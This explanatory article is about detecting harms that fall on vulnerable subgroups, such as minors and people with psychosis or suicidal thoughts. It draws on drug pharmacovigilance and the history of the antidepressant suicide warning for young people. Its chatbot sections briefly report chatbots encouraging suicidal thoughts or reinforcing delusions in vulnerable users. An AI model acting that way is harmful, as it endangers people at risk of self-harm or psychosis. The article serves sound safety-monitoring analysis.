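# Detecting and warning about AI harms concentrated in vulnerable users

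## Why an average can hide harm to a small group

Subgroup harm is harm that falls mainly on an identifiable part of a product's users, so that the average over all users shows little or nothing. Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. Antidepressants, for instance, raised the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in trials with young people but not in trials with older adults. AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now raise the same concern. Some 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), a study of 185 accounts of harm, so harm to even a very small share of them would affect many people.

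The groups of most concern are minors, people with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) and people already thinking about suicide. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on how chatbots and mental illness can reinforce each other, argues that people vulnerable to mental health difficulties face the greatest risk, but that chatbots probably amplify everyone else's beliefs too, more subtly. If so, vulnerability is a matter of degree, and any cutoff for who counts as vulnerable is partly a matter of convenience. A cutoff is still useful, as some arithmetic shows.

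### An invented example

Suppose a product has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are vulnerable. Without the product, 2% of the vulnerable users and 0.1% of the others would have a crisis in a given year, such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode. The product raises the rate to 4% among vulnerable users and lowers it to 0.08% among the others, perhaps because most people find it comforting.

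| Group | Users | Crises without the product | Crises with it | Relative risk | Risk difference per 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10,000 | 200 | 400 | 2.0 | +200 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 | 792 | 0.8 | −2 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,190 | 1,192 | 1.002 | +0.02 |

Relative risk is the risk with the product divided by the risk without it, and risk difference is the risk with the product minus the risk without it. A relative risk of 2 sounds alarming whether the risk rose from 2% to 4% or from one in a million to two in a million, and you need the risk difference to tell those cases apart.

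Although the vulnerable group's risk has doubled, a company that watched only the bottom row would see 1,192 crises where it expected 1,190. Chance alone moves a count of that size by 30 or 40, so nobody would notice the two extra.

These numbers were chosen so that benefit and harm almost cancel, which won't happen so neatly in real products. But dilution alone can hide the harm almost as well. If there is no benefit, so the crisis rate for everyone else stays at 0.1%, and the product has only 50,000 users, expected crises rise from about 60 to about 70. A count near 60 typically varies by about 8 through chance, so a rise of 10 could easily be mistaken for random variation.

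The average also hides a better option. If the company could identify the 10,000 vulnerable people and withhold the product from them, the total would fall to 992, because everyone else would still benefit. This figure is correct only if those who lose the product return to their earlier risk, which may not be true of someone who has come to rely on it.

### Why tests before release miss it

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tries it out on volunteers and patients in clinical trials, and these are smaller than many people would guess. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, went through the 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Leaving aside drugs for rare diseases, the median medicine had reached 1,787 people before approval. (Vaccines do better, with a median of 9,772.)

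If 1,787 people from the invented population used the invented product, about 18 of them would be vulnerable. The expected number of crises among those 18 would be 0.36 at a 2% risk and 0.71 at a 4% risk, so in practice researchers would see none or one either way. By the standard formula, they would need roughly 1,140 vulnerable people using the product and another 1,140 not using it to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling of risk. To find that many by recruiting at random, they would have to enrol well over 200,000 people.

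Drug trials also don't recruit at random. *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* points out that they usually leave out pregnant women, older people and children, although doctors later give the drugs to all of these groups.

Trials are also short. An international guideline from the 1990s recommends that for long-term medicines at least 300 people should have taken the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that the six-month figure was met for only 83 of 154 such medicines, though for another 57 the public documents gave no number. The same guideline, which Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, publishes, does not require trials to characterise side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The extra crises in the invented example affect 1 user in 5,000, so they would fall below that threshold.

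Many harms are therefore discovered only after a drug is approved. Janet Fricker, reporting for the cancer news site ecancer, described a study of the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Within ten years of approval, about 31% of them had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a public safety communication or a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label. The median time to the first event was 4.2 years. Not all of these events involved harm to a subgroup, but they give an idea of how much the trials missed.

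Reiter (2026) notes in *AI in Healthcare* that most of the trials he has seen on harm from health chatbots use pretend patients. A volunteer playing a suicidal patient can expose a bad answer, but this doesn't show how the answer would affect someone who is suicidal.

### The trouble with checking every group

Checking each group separately can reveal harm that the average hides, but checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. Researchers commonly treat a difference as real if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, if a product harms nobody, checking 20 unrelated groups has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and checking 100 would produce about five on average.

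Researchers can set a stricter threshold to make up for this, but harm in small groups then becomes harder to detect. With 20 groups to check, the usual correction cuts the 5% to 0.25%, which raises the number of vulnerable people needed on each side of the comparison from 1,140 to about 2,170. No statistical method entirely avoids this trade-off between preventing false alarms and detecting real harm. The usual compromise is to name a few groups in advance, with a reason for choosing them, and to treat any other finding as a hunch that needs fresh data.

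Errors in the records make harm to a small group even harder to identify. *The post-marketing safety of venlafaxine*, an analysis of two decades of US reports on one antidepressant, found male patients whose recorded problem was exposure during pregnancy, probably because of data-entry or linkage errors. A few such errors hardly affect a total of thousands, but they could account for the entire finding in a subgroup of thirty.

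### From report to restriction

Drug regulators monitor medicines after they go on sale to catch harms that trials miss, a practice called pharmacovigilance. This work became urgent after thalidomide, which pregnant women took for morning sickness in the late 1950s, caused serious birth defects in thousands of babies. Britain responded in 1964 with the Yellow Card scheme, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Why pharmacy students should know about the Yellow Card scheme* recounts, and asked health professionals to report reactions they suspected a drug had caused. Patients and relatives can now report them too.

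The basic data are spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected harm from users, relatives or professionals. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) requires only four things for a report: an event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. Reporters don't have to prove that the product caused the harm. However, most harms are never reported (under-reporting), and publicity can sharply increase the number of reports without any increase in harm (stimulated reporting).

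Incident reports also don't show exposure, meaning how many people used the product or how often, which is needed to turn a count into a rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates the problem. The paper's question is how often a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, as a share of the conversations in which US users seek support over them. But the available data were counts of incidents in a database built from news coverage, where matching incidents rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. A survey cited in the paper found that the share of US adults using chatbots for health information had doubled over about the same time. Growth in use might therefore account for a doubling in incidents, or for more if use for emotional support grew faster than use for health information. The rest of the nearly tenfold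 rise could be due to more harm or to more journalists looking for it.

Regulators call information a signal if it suggests that a product may cause a harm and is strong enough to investigate, even though it doesn't prove cause. *Pharmacovigilance*, from Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, explains that software helps find signals by comparing the frequency of each drug-reaction pairing with the background frequency of other pairings in the database, a technique called disproportionality analysis. According to EMA's *Signal management*, European regulators also keep a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, and give reports of these special attention regardless of the statistics. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because a few reports of them would prove little.

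The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal to include new aspects of a known problem, such as a change in its distribution by age, sex or country. A side effect already on a drug's label can therefore become a signal again if it turns out to cluster in teenagers.

Assessors then investigate whether the timing fits, whether the symptom stopped when the patient stopped the drug and came back when she restarted, whether larger doses did more harm, and how the number of cases compares with exposure. They also examine trials, health records and published studies. Some signals do not hold up at this stage, and EMA calls those refuted. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* is a quarterly list of drugs under evaluation, with a warning that being listed does not mean a drug has the risk.

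If the harm looks real, the usual response is to add a warning to the label, lower the dose, or restrict who may take the drug. Withdrawal from the market is rare.

Healy argues in *Pharmacovigilance* (2024) that drug labels describe average effects, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. He also complains that European and US regulators remove names from reports on arrival, so nobody can call the patient to ask what happened next. By his account, he and his colleagues once sent the European agency more than 80 reports from patients who had agreed to be named, and it contacted none of them, although the labels did eventually change. Not every regulator works this way, since MHRA staff sometimes contact the person who reported. But the complaint is serious for a small group, because a few well-investigated cases may be all the evidence there is.

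### What is different about chatbots

A tablet keeps the same formula for decades, so reports from different years concern the same product, but developers replace or adjust chatbot models within months. If the first safety event took 4.2 years to appear, most models would already have been replaced or changed. A user who stops and later starts again may also be talking to a different model, which undermines one of the investigator's best tests, checking whether the harm returns when use resumes. Even two people using the same model at the same time don't receive the same product, because its responses depend on what each of them types.

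Chatbots also have no prescriber. With a prescription drug, a doctor decides whether the patient should have it, sets the dose and usually records a diagnosis. Those records later help to show who was exposed and how vulnerable they were. Anyone can open a chatbot in the middle of a psychotic episode and talk for as long as they like. In several of the suicides that made the news, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, the person had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages. Researchers still have to work out whether that is a high dose, and what it is a dose of.

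Despite these difficulties, chatbot developers have a large advantage over drug companies, which don't see patients take their drugs. A chatbot developer typically has the conversations themselves, along with counts of users and messages, while a drug regulator could only estimate the equivalent figures for a drug. Users and governments have less to work with. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risks continuously, notes that users may have little access to the records that would help them understand what went wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends adverse event reporting partly to narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know.

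Drug companies have stricter duties to look for harm than chatbot companies do. EMA guidance tells them to screen the websites and apps they control for reports of side effects, and they must report urgent cases to the regulator within 15 days. The EU's AI Act calls for tracking of serious incidents with general-purpose AI, but Reiter notes that governments don't mandate reports of chatbot incidents and that coverage is very uneven as a result. Britain's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about software and AI that count as medical devices, but that category excludes many products people use for comfort or company. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the scheme to cover mental health harms from AI and adding secure conversation logs that investigators could consult like a flight recorder.

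Without a proper channel for reporting problems, the number of complaints determines which problems get noticed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a case in which OpenAI noticed a problem because enough users had tweeted about it. That works for a fault that annoys everybody, but it seems unlikely to work for one that hurts one user in several thousand, when some of those affected are too unwell to post about it.

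A developer that holds the records still has to split them by group. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which adapts drug safety monitoring to AI, gives the example of a jump in the length of chat sessions. A jump among adults may reflect healthy interest, while the same jump among adolescents may reflect a one-sided emotional dependence on the chatbot. The paper proposes a separate baseline for each group. But unless users disclose their age or diagnosis, the developer has to infer from their messages which of them are adolescents and which are psychotic, and every wrong guess puts a user in the wrong group.

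## Antidepressants and young people: how the suicide risk was found

Depression itself can make people suicidal, so when someone taking an antidepressant attempts suicide, the illness is an obvious explanation and any effect of the drug is hard to detect. The FDA's outside advisers considered the question in 1991, after concern about fluoxetine (Prozac), and found no clear evidence of a raised risk. In 2004 its advisers looked at new evidence on children and adolescents and recommended a boxed warning. Patients' accounts helped start the search that led to the warning, but the discovery that the risk depended on age came from clinical trials that drug companies had already run.

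### The emails to Panorama

Much of the early concern was about paroxetine, sold in Britain as Seroxat. Like fluoxetine, it is an SSRI, a type of antidepressant that came into use in the late 1980s. On 13 October 2002 the BBC programme Panorama broadcast "Secrets of Seroxat" to an estimated 4.4 million people and received 1,374 emails in response. For *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (2002), Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues read all the emails and compared them with the Yellow Cards that health professionals had sent to the British drug regulator.

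The emails and the Yellow Cards had similar numbers of attempted suicides, 47 and 49, but the emails contained 92 references to thoughts of violence or self-harm and the Yellow Cards only 2. One likely reason is that a suicide attempt often brings a patient to a doctor's attention. The regulator learns of a frightening thought only if the patient mentions it and the doctor suspects the drug and fills in a card.

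The contrast is probably less stark than 92 to 2. A later paper by two of the same researchers quotes at least four Yellow Cards that describe suicidal thoughts, so the figure of 2 may partly reflect how the regulator filed its reports. The emails were also a skewed sample, since they came from people who had just watched a programme about suicide and Seroxat. The researchers declared competing interests. Two worked for the BBC, which paid the other two for the analysis, and Medawar had been in dispute with the regulator for years.

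Most of the emails left out the patient's age, the dose and the length of treatment. They were evidence of paroxetine's possible effects, but not of how common those effects were or whether young people faced a greater risk.

### What the coding hid

The regulator's staff translated each Yellow Card into standard medical terms so that a computer could count it. Patients coming off paroxetine often described sensations like electric shocks in the head. Medawar and colleagues found that staff had filed 52 such reports under "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling or numbness, without identifying them separately. Staff had put another seven references to electric shock under "injury and poisoning", as if the patients had received actual electric shocks.

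In *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, Medawar and Herxheimer (2003) examined anonymised printouts of individual reports. Under injury and poisoning, they found withdrawal symptoms coded as travel sickness and, in one case, as heat stroke. More seriously, the same category included 35 "non-accidental overdoses", many of which looked like suicide attempts. Anyone who counted only the reports coded as suicidal behaviour would have missed them.

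Coding also obscured when the harm occurred. Just over a third of the 91 separate reports of suicidal behaviour had a coded time of onset. Of those, 16 fell in the first week of treatment, two in the second and three in the third. Medawar and Herxheimer read the text of all 91 and linked 11 to an increase in dose and 16 to withdrawal. One report had a coded onset of 181 days, but its text showed that the patient had killed himself four days after abruptly stopping the drug. They concluded that at least half of the reports involved a change in the amount of drug in the body, a pattern nobody had noticed before.

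But the timing has another possible explanation. In 2004, an expert group on SSRIs set up by Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines (CSM) pointed out that depressed patients are most likely to harm themselves around the time they first seek help, which is also when many of them start taking a drug. Reports would therefore cluster in the first week even if the drug were harmless. Similarly, a doctor may raise the dose because a patient is getting worse. The group judged the evidence on dose changes "not robust", though it advised doctors to watch patients closely at those times.

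The patients were largely right about withdrawal. An earlier official analysis of Yellow Cards had described withdrawal reactions as generally rare and mild, but Medawar and Herxheimer point out that it classified 60% of them as moderate and 20% as severe. The CSM group accepted that some were severe and disabling.

### What publicity does to the count

Panorama returned to the subject in May 2003 and October 2004, so researchers could check how reporting changed after each broadcast. Martin, May and Gunnell (2006), in *Did intense adverse media publicity impact on prescribing of paroxetine*, found short-term peaks in Yellow Cards about paroxetine. According to the University of Bristol's *Panorama investigations linked to rise in adverse drug reports* (2006), doctors' reports rose 61% around the three programmes, from 8.3 to 13.4 per 100,000 prescriptions, but only from 7.6 to 8.0 around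 five regulatory announcements.

These are rates per prescription, so wider use of paroxetine can't explain the 61% increase, and the BBC's programmes about the drug are unlikely to have made it more dangerous. Some of the extra reports probably described real reactions that doctors would otherwise not have reported, while others may have described symptoms the drug didn't cause. We can't tell from the count alone how many there were of each.

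In a later and more extreme case, New Zealand's side-effect reports for another antidepressant, venlafaxine, rose from an average of 6 a month to 79 during television coverage of a switch to a generic version, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. People can feel a side effect because they expect it (the nocebo effect), so publicity may cause some symptoms as well as reports of them.

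This is a good reason not to use the Panorama emails to measure how common the reactions were. But Medawar and colleagues also analysed more than 800 messages that users had posted on a website before the first broadcast. Publicity is a poor explanation for these earlier messages, which described the same electric sensations during withdrawal. Hostility to the drug is also unlikely to explain all the complaints, because 40% of the people who wrote to Panorama in favour of paroxetine reported significant problems when they tried to stop. The evidence on suicidal thoughts had no comparable check, because the website messages mostly concerned withdrawal.

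### Letting patients report directly

At the time of the first programme, patients in Britain couldn't send in a Yellow Card themselves. The regulator held that medical interpretation of a suspected reaction was vital. In 2003 it started a pilot in which patients could report by telephone through nurses. Social Audit's *May 2004* (2004), an update from the campaign group Medawar worked for, records the announcement that patients would be able to report side effects. A patient version of the form was in use by September 2005.

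*Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) covered the first two years of patient reporting, when 5,180 patients and 20,949 health professionals sent in reports. Patients described reactions in more detail than professionals did and more often explained how the reactions had affected their lives. About the same proportion of reports from each group were serious. When the researchers added the patients' reports to the professionals', they identified 47 serious reactions not in the official product information.

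When the patients' reports were combined with the professionals', some potential signals that had stood out in the professionals' reports disappeared, although the researchers gained more signals than they lost. Analysing each set separately as well as together would avoid some of that loss. In 2009 only 8.5% of the public had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, so few people knew they could report at all.

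### From reports to trials

The expert group began work in May 2003 in response to continuing public concern, and soon received data from trials of paroxetine in children and adolescents. GSK, the drug's manufacturer, later described the results in a study plan. Among about 1,000 children, those taking paroxetine were more likely than those taking a placebo to have events that suggested suicidal thoughts or behaviour. None of the children died by suicide. Trials in adults had found no such increase.

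Unlike spontaneous reports, a randomized trial can separate the effects of the drug from those of the illness. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, so both groups should start out about equally ill. If suicidal thoughts are then more common in the group on the drug, depression alone doesn't explain the difference.

In June 2003 the CSM advised doctors that paroxetine's risks outweighed its benefits in under-18s with depression. By December it had reached the same judgement on five other antidepressants, and it considered the benefits greater than the risks only for fluoxetine.

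The FDA also began a review and found that some events were mislabelled. In one company's paediatric trial, events that looked suicidal were labelled "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood. Other events were wrongly labelled as suicidal, including that of a girl who had slapped herself in the face, which was counted as a suicide attempt. Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, analysed 22 trials with 4,250 patients without reclassifying the events, and found that young people on antidepressants were nearly twice as likely to become suicidal as those on placebo. *Clinical perspective on pediatric depression*, in The Hospitalist, recounts that FDA officials cancelled his scheduled testimony at a public hearing in February 2004, which prompted an investigation in Congress. The FDA wanted outside experts to reclassify the events first.

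### Reclassifying the events

Researchers at Columbia University ran the reclassification. The companies had searched their trial records for words such as "overdose" and "cut" and found 114 possibly suicidal events. To catch cases the search had missed, the researchers added all accidental injuries and serious events, such as hospital admissions, which brought the total to 427. The companies wrote a short account of each event. The FDA and the Columbia team then removed anything that might reveal whether the patient had taken the drug or the placebo, including the original label.

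Nine experts on suicide rated the accounts, three to each event. The three agreed straight away on 86% of the events and settled the rest by discussion. The experts identified 26 possible cases that the companies had labelled as something else. One was an 11-year-old boy who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself, which had been labelled as a worsening of his depression. They also ruled out 12 of the companies' cases. The number of events classified as suicide attempts fell from 78 to 34, mainly because the companies had used that term too loosely.

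The experts didn't know whether each patient had taken the drug or a placebo, so they could not favour either side, even unconsciously. But they depended on what the trial doctors had written down, and those doctors had not systematically asked patients about suicidal thoughts. If a patient never mentioned such thoughts, the experts had no record of them to reclassify.

### The result in children and adolescents

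Tarek Hammad and colleagues at the FDA used the new classifications to pool 24 trials of nine antidepressants, with 4,582 patients. They counted suicidal thoughts and behaviour together as a single outcome, suicidality. The relative risk was 1.95, close to Mosholder's earlier estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 2.98. The interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and a relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

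*Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* gives the underlying rates as about 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo. The invented example earlier used the same rates for vulnerable users, and detecting the difference there took about 1,140 people in each group. The real trials averaged only about 190 patients across both groups, so it's not surprising that only one of the 24 found a statistically significant increase on its own. The risk became clear only when the FDA combined the trials.

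The risk difference was 0.02, or about one extra case of suicidality for every 50 young people treated. The confidence interval was 0.01 to 0.03, so the true figure could be as low as one in 100 or as high as one in 33.

Most young people who have suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves, so this result does not mean one extra suicide for every 50 patients. The trials were too small to measure any effect on deaths. Even if 1 patient in 1,500 died by suicide during a trial, a group of 4,582 would have about a 5% chance of including no suicides.

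The figure also covers only the first weeks of treatment, since most trials lasted 4 to 16 weeks. Antidepressant trials have typically excluded patients who were already suicidal, so the result may not apply to the people doctors worry about most. The figure is also an average over several drugs and diagnoses, and for SSRIs in young people with depression, the relative risk was somewhat lower, at 1.66. Shortly before the advisers met in September 2004, Laughren (2004), who led the FDA's team on psychiatric drugs, cautioned them in *Overview for September 13 & 14, 2004 Meeting* that the data were not "black and white", because results differed between drugs and even between trials of the same drug.

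### Where the risk stops

The advisers asked the FDA to look for the same effect in adults. The agency gathered 372 trials with 99,231 participants. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (Stone, Laughren and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. The main analysis covered the 77,207 people with psychiatric conditions. The table gives odds ratios, which are almost the same as relative risks when an event is rare.

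| Age | Participants | Odds ratio for suicidality (95% interval) | Extra cases per 1,000 treated (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 7,401 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | +5.3 (0.6 to 10.1) |
| 25 to 64 | 63,457 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | −1.5 (−2.8 to −0.1) |
| 65 and over | 6,304 | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | −6.3 (−10.8 to −1.9) |
| All adults | 77,207 | 0.83 (0.69 to 1.00) | −1.3 (−2.6 to 0.0) |

The drugs seemed slightly protective when the results were averaged over all adults. Only about a tenth of the participants were under 25, so their higher risk did not show in the average. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure depended on who was in the trials, and that the drugs would probably have looked more dangerous if the participants had been younger.

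The evidence is weaker for young adults than for children. The interval for young adults' odds ratio just includes 1, although the interval for extra cases excludes zero. When the researchers counted suicidal behaviour but not suicidal thoughts, the odds ratio rose to 2.30 (interval 1.04 to 5.09), though this result was based on 40 people. The absolute increase was also much smaller, at about one extra case of suicidality per 190 young adults treated, compared with one per 50 children and adolescents.

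One reason to take the result seriously is that the researchers decided in advance which groups to test, rather than searching through dozens for a raised risk. They planned to test all adults first and then those under 25, because the paediatric trials had already suggested a risk in young people. The British expert group had looked at young adults in 2004 and found no clear evidence of a raised risk, though it recommended close monitoring as a precaution.

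Small numbers could also suggest a risk that larger datasets didn't show. Aursnes, Tvete and colleagues (2005), in *Suicide attempts in clinical trials with paroxetine randomised against placebo*, found seven suicide attempts among adults taking paroxetine and one among those on placebo, and argued for a warning. In the FDA's much larger set of adult trials, paroxetine's odds ratio for suicidality was 0.93, with no sign of an overall increase. The two analyses used different outcomes, so they don't directly contradict each other, but eight events are too few to support a firm conclusion.

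A more basic objection is that antidepressants might make people more likely to talk about suicidal thoughts without making them more suicidal. Recovering patients may find it easier to speak, and those with side effects see the doctor more often. Stone and colleagues reply that this wouldn't easily explain why the effect changed with age, or why it was stronger for behaviour than for thoughts. The effect also appeared strongest in young adults with psychiatric conditions other than depression, who had less depression to recover from. The reply seems persuasive, although the numbers in that group were small.

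Stone and colleagues suggest instead that the drugs have two separate effects, provoking suicidal thoughts or behaviour in some patients and relieving the depression that causes them in others. The balance would then shift with age, from harm in the young to benefit in the old, though the trials can't show why it would.

### A disagreement about what the risk means

In April 2007 Jeffrey Bridge, David Brent and colleagues published a new analysis of 27 antidepressant trials in young people. They concluded that the benefits appeared to be much greater than the risks of suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to The Pink Sheet's *Antidepressant pediatric risk re-examined* (2007). The benefit was strongest for anxiety disorders and more modest for major depression. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reports that in their analysis,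 61% of patients with depression responded to treatment, compared with 50% on placebo.

That is about 11 extra patients helped for every 100 treated. The FDA's figures imply two extra cases of suicidality per 100. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes another analysis that found rates of 3% and 2%, which implies only one. So for every additional young person who became suicidal, between 5 and 11 additional patients got better. Whether the benefit justifies the risk depends partly on how severe the suicidality is and whether a safer treatment is available. The psychologist David Antonuccio argued in Scientific American that other treatments carried less risk, even if they were less effective. But the two sides disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the risk, since neither denied that some young patients had become more suicidal.

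### What the warning told doctors

The FDA issued public advisories in June and October 2003, while it was still examining the evidence. In March 2004 it asked manufacturers to add a warning for patients of all ages. Under this warning, as Laughren describes it, doctors were to watch patients closely for worsening depression or suicidality, especially at the start of treatment and when the dose changed, and to consider changing the treatment if severe symptoms appeared suddenly. Families were to look out for symptoms such as agitation, insomnia and panic attacks, and report them to the doctor. At that stage, the warning included a statement that the drugs had not been shown to cause suicidality.

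After the September 2004 meeting, the advisers recommended a boxed warning about the risk in children and adolescents, which reached drug labels early in 2005. According to *Risk of Adverse Behavioral Effects With Pediatric use of Antidepressants*, the main message was still to monitor patients closely when treatment starts or changes. The warning did not forbid doctors from prescribing the drugs to young people.

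According to *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts*, one of the two advisory committees behind the original boxed warning recommended in December 2006 that the FDA extend it to young adults, and the agency asked manufacturers to do so in May 2007. The revised warning covered everyone under 25 and gave the results by age, including the lower risk in people over 65. It also stated that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, which Scientific American called unusual. By then antidepressant prescriptions had fallen, and some doctors feared that the original warning was scaring away patients who needed treatment. The boxed warning was still in force in late 2024, when Eugene (2024), in *Country-specific psychopharmacological risk of reporting suicidality comparing 38 antidepressants and lithium*, used the FDA's spontaneous reports to test whether it was still valid.

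## Did the antidepressant warning do more harm than good?

In its boxed warning, the FDA asked doctors to watch young patients more closely, not to stop treating them. There is little sign that doctors watched patients more closely, but good evidence that they prescribed fewer antidepressants. Some researchers believe that the lost treatment led to more suicide attempts and deaths among young people. If they are right, the warning left the people it was supposed to protect worse off than no warning would have. But the evidence that suicidal behaviour rose is much weaker than the evidence that prescribing fell.

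The idea that the warning did more harm than good spread after 2007, when Robert Gibbons and colleagues pointed out that US youth suicides had risen 14% between 2003 and 2004. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans and colleagues, 2020), which defends the warning, replies that the FDA announced the boxed warning only in October 2004, so it can't explain a rise over the whole year. The first advisories, however, came out in 2003. Gibbons's team also predicted that suicides among under-15s would be 18% higher in 2005 than in 2003, but no substantial increase appeared. Youth suicides are rare enough that the number varies considerably from year to year, so a comparison of two or three years can support almost any conclusion.

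### Projecting the old trend

Nobody could randomly assign half of America's doctors to receive the warning. The best substitute is an interrupted time series. Researchers measure an outcome at regular intervals for several years before a policy, project that trend forward, and compare the projection with what happened. In its simplest form, the model for the rate Y at time t is

Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂W + β₃(t − T)W

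where T is the date of the policy, and W is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The first two terms are the old trend. β₂ measures any sudden jump at time T, and β₃ measures any change in slope. The estimated effect at a later date is therefore β₂ + β₃(t − T), the gap between the new line and the old one.

This is better than comparing averages before and after the policy, because it accounts for any rise that was already under way. But it assumes the old trend would otherwise have continued, and it can't separate the policy's effects from those of anything else that changed at about the same time.

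Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, applied the method to records from 11 US health plans. They used 15 quarters from before the warnings, beginning in 2000, and 24 quarters from 2005 to 2010. They left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, when the FDA issued its advisories and announced the boxed warning amid heavy news coverage. The insurance records often did not show whether an injury was deliberate, so the researchers used hospital admissions and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind, here mostly tranquillisers) as a proxy for suicide attempts.

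The table compares the last quarter of 2006 with the projection.

| Age | People in the study | Change in antidepressant use (95% interval) | Change in poisonings (95% interval) | Extra poisonings per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 1.1 million | −31.0% (−33.0 to −29.0) | +21.7% (4.9 to 38.5) | 2 |
| 18 to 29 | 1.4 million | −24.3% (−25.4 to −23.2) | +33.7% (26.9 to 40.4) | 4 |
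| 30 to 64 | 5 million | −14.5% (−16.0 to −12.9) | +5.2% (−6.5 to 16.9) | 0.5 |

There were about 77 extra poisonings among the 2.5 million people in the two younger groups. Suicides did not change in any age group, but this is weak evidence that the warning was harmless. Lu and colleagues' rates for adolescents imply only about three to nine suicides a quarter, too few to reveal a modest increase.

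Spielmans and colleagues object that the percentages make the fall in prescribing look dramatic, when antidepressant use among young people in the study had roughly levelled off. Both descriptions fit the data, because the 31% fall is measured against a trend that was rising quickly before the warnings. The figures imply that about 1.6% of adolescents received an antidepressant in that quarter, compared with about 2.3% predicted by the trend. Much of that gap is growth that didn't happen, and if growth would have slowed even without the warnings, 31% overstates their effect.

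The results for boys and girls also fit poorly with the theory that lost treatment caused the poisonings. Among adolescents, antidepressant use fell further in girls (35%) than in boys (26%). Yet poisonings roughly doubled in boys and rose only 1.7% in girls, a change that could easily be due to chance. Among young adults, poisonings rose by about a third in both sexes.

### Do poisonings measure suicide attempts?

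The BMJ published seven critical letters that October. *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014), a BMJ blog post by the associate editor Peter Doshi, summarises them and notes that the study had received far more attention than letters ever do. Most of the criticism concerned the study's use of poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Mark Olfson and Michael Schoenbaum doubted that the proxy was valid, and Peter Gøtzsche argued that people on SSRIs tend to use violent methods such as hanging. Moore (2014), in *Antidepressants increase, rather than decrease, risk of suicidal behaviours in younger patients*, alleged four flaws, each "fatal" to the argument on its own.

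Using psychotropic poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts can miss real attempts and count poisonings that were not attempts. Lu and colleagues had cited a figure of 79.7% for the share of these poisonings that were attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from British Columbia, and that the same validation study found only 67.2% in its American data. Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who worked on the validation study, were among the critics. They estimated that the measure detects about 40% of attempts.

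In *Authors' reply*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014) checked the measure in three health plans that recorded the cause of injuries more reliably. It detected roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts in those plans. Between 35% and 80% of the poisonings were deliberate overdoses, and among adolescents the range was 62% to 80%. They conceded that the measure was imperfect, but argued that missing many attempts would make a real change harder to detect and would not create a false one.

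They are right as long as the measure misses the same share of attempts throughout. If it always detects 40% of them, a 20% rise in attempts still produces a 20% rise in the count. The false positives are more of a problem. If a third of the poisonings were accidents or recreational overdoses, those would have had to double to produce the whole 34% rise among young adults. If two thirds were, a rise of about 50% in them would have been enough. Neither seems impossible over several years, though the paper reports that the trends in both prescribing and poisonings changed abruptly, at a date specified in advance.

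Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with poisonings by any drug, including painkillers. These rose 13.9% among adolescents, which supports the original finding. The researchers found no change among young adults, who had the larger rise in psychotropic poisonings. A small increase might not show up in the wider category, but the result still fits the theory poorly.

Critics raised another apparent contradiction. If fewer young people had antidepressants at home, they had fewer drugs to overdose on. This objection isn't decisive, because most of the poisonings researchers studied when validating the measure involved tranquillisers, and someone can overdose on a relative's tablets.

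Barber and her co-authors cited five other data sources that showed no increase in suicide attempts or deaths. Lu and colleagues replied that one of these sources, on emergency visits for self-harm, seemed to show spikes among 10- to 17-year-olds in 2004 and 2005. They admitted that the data didn't go back far enough before the warnings to prove anything.

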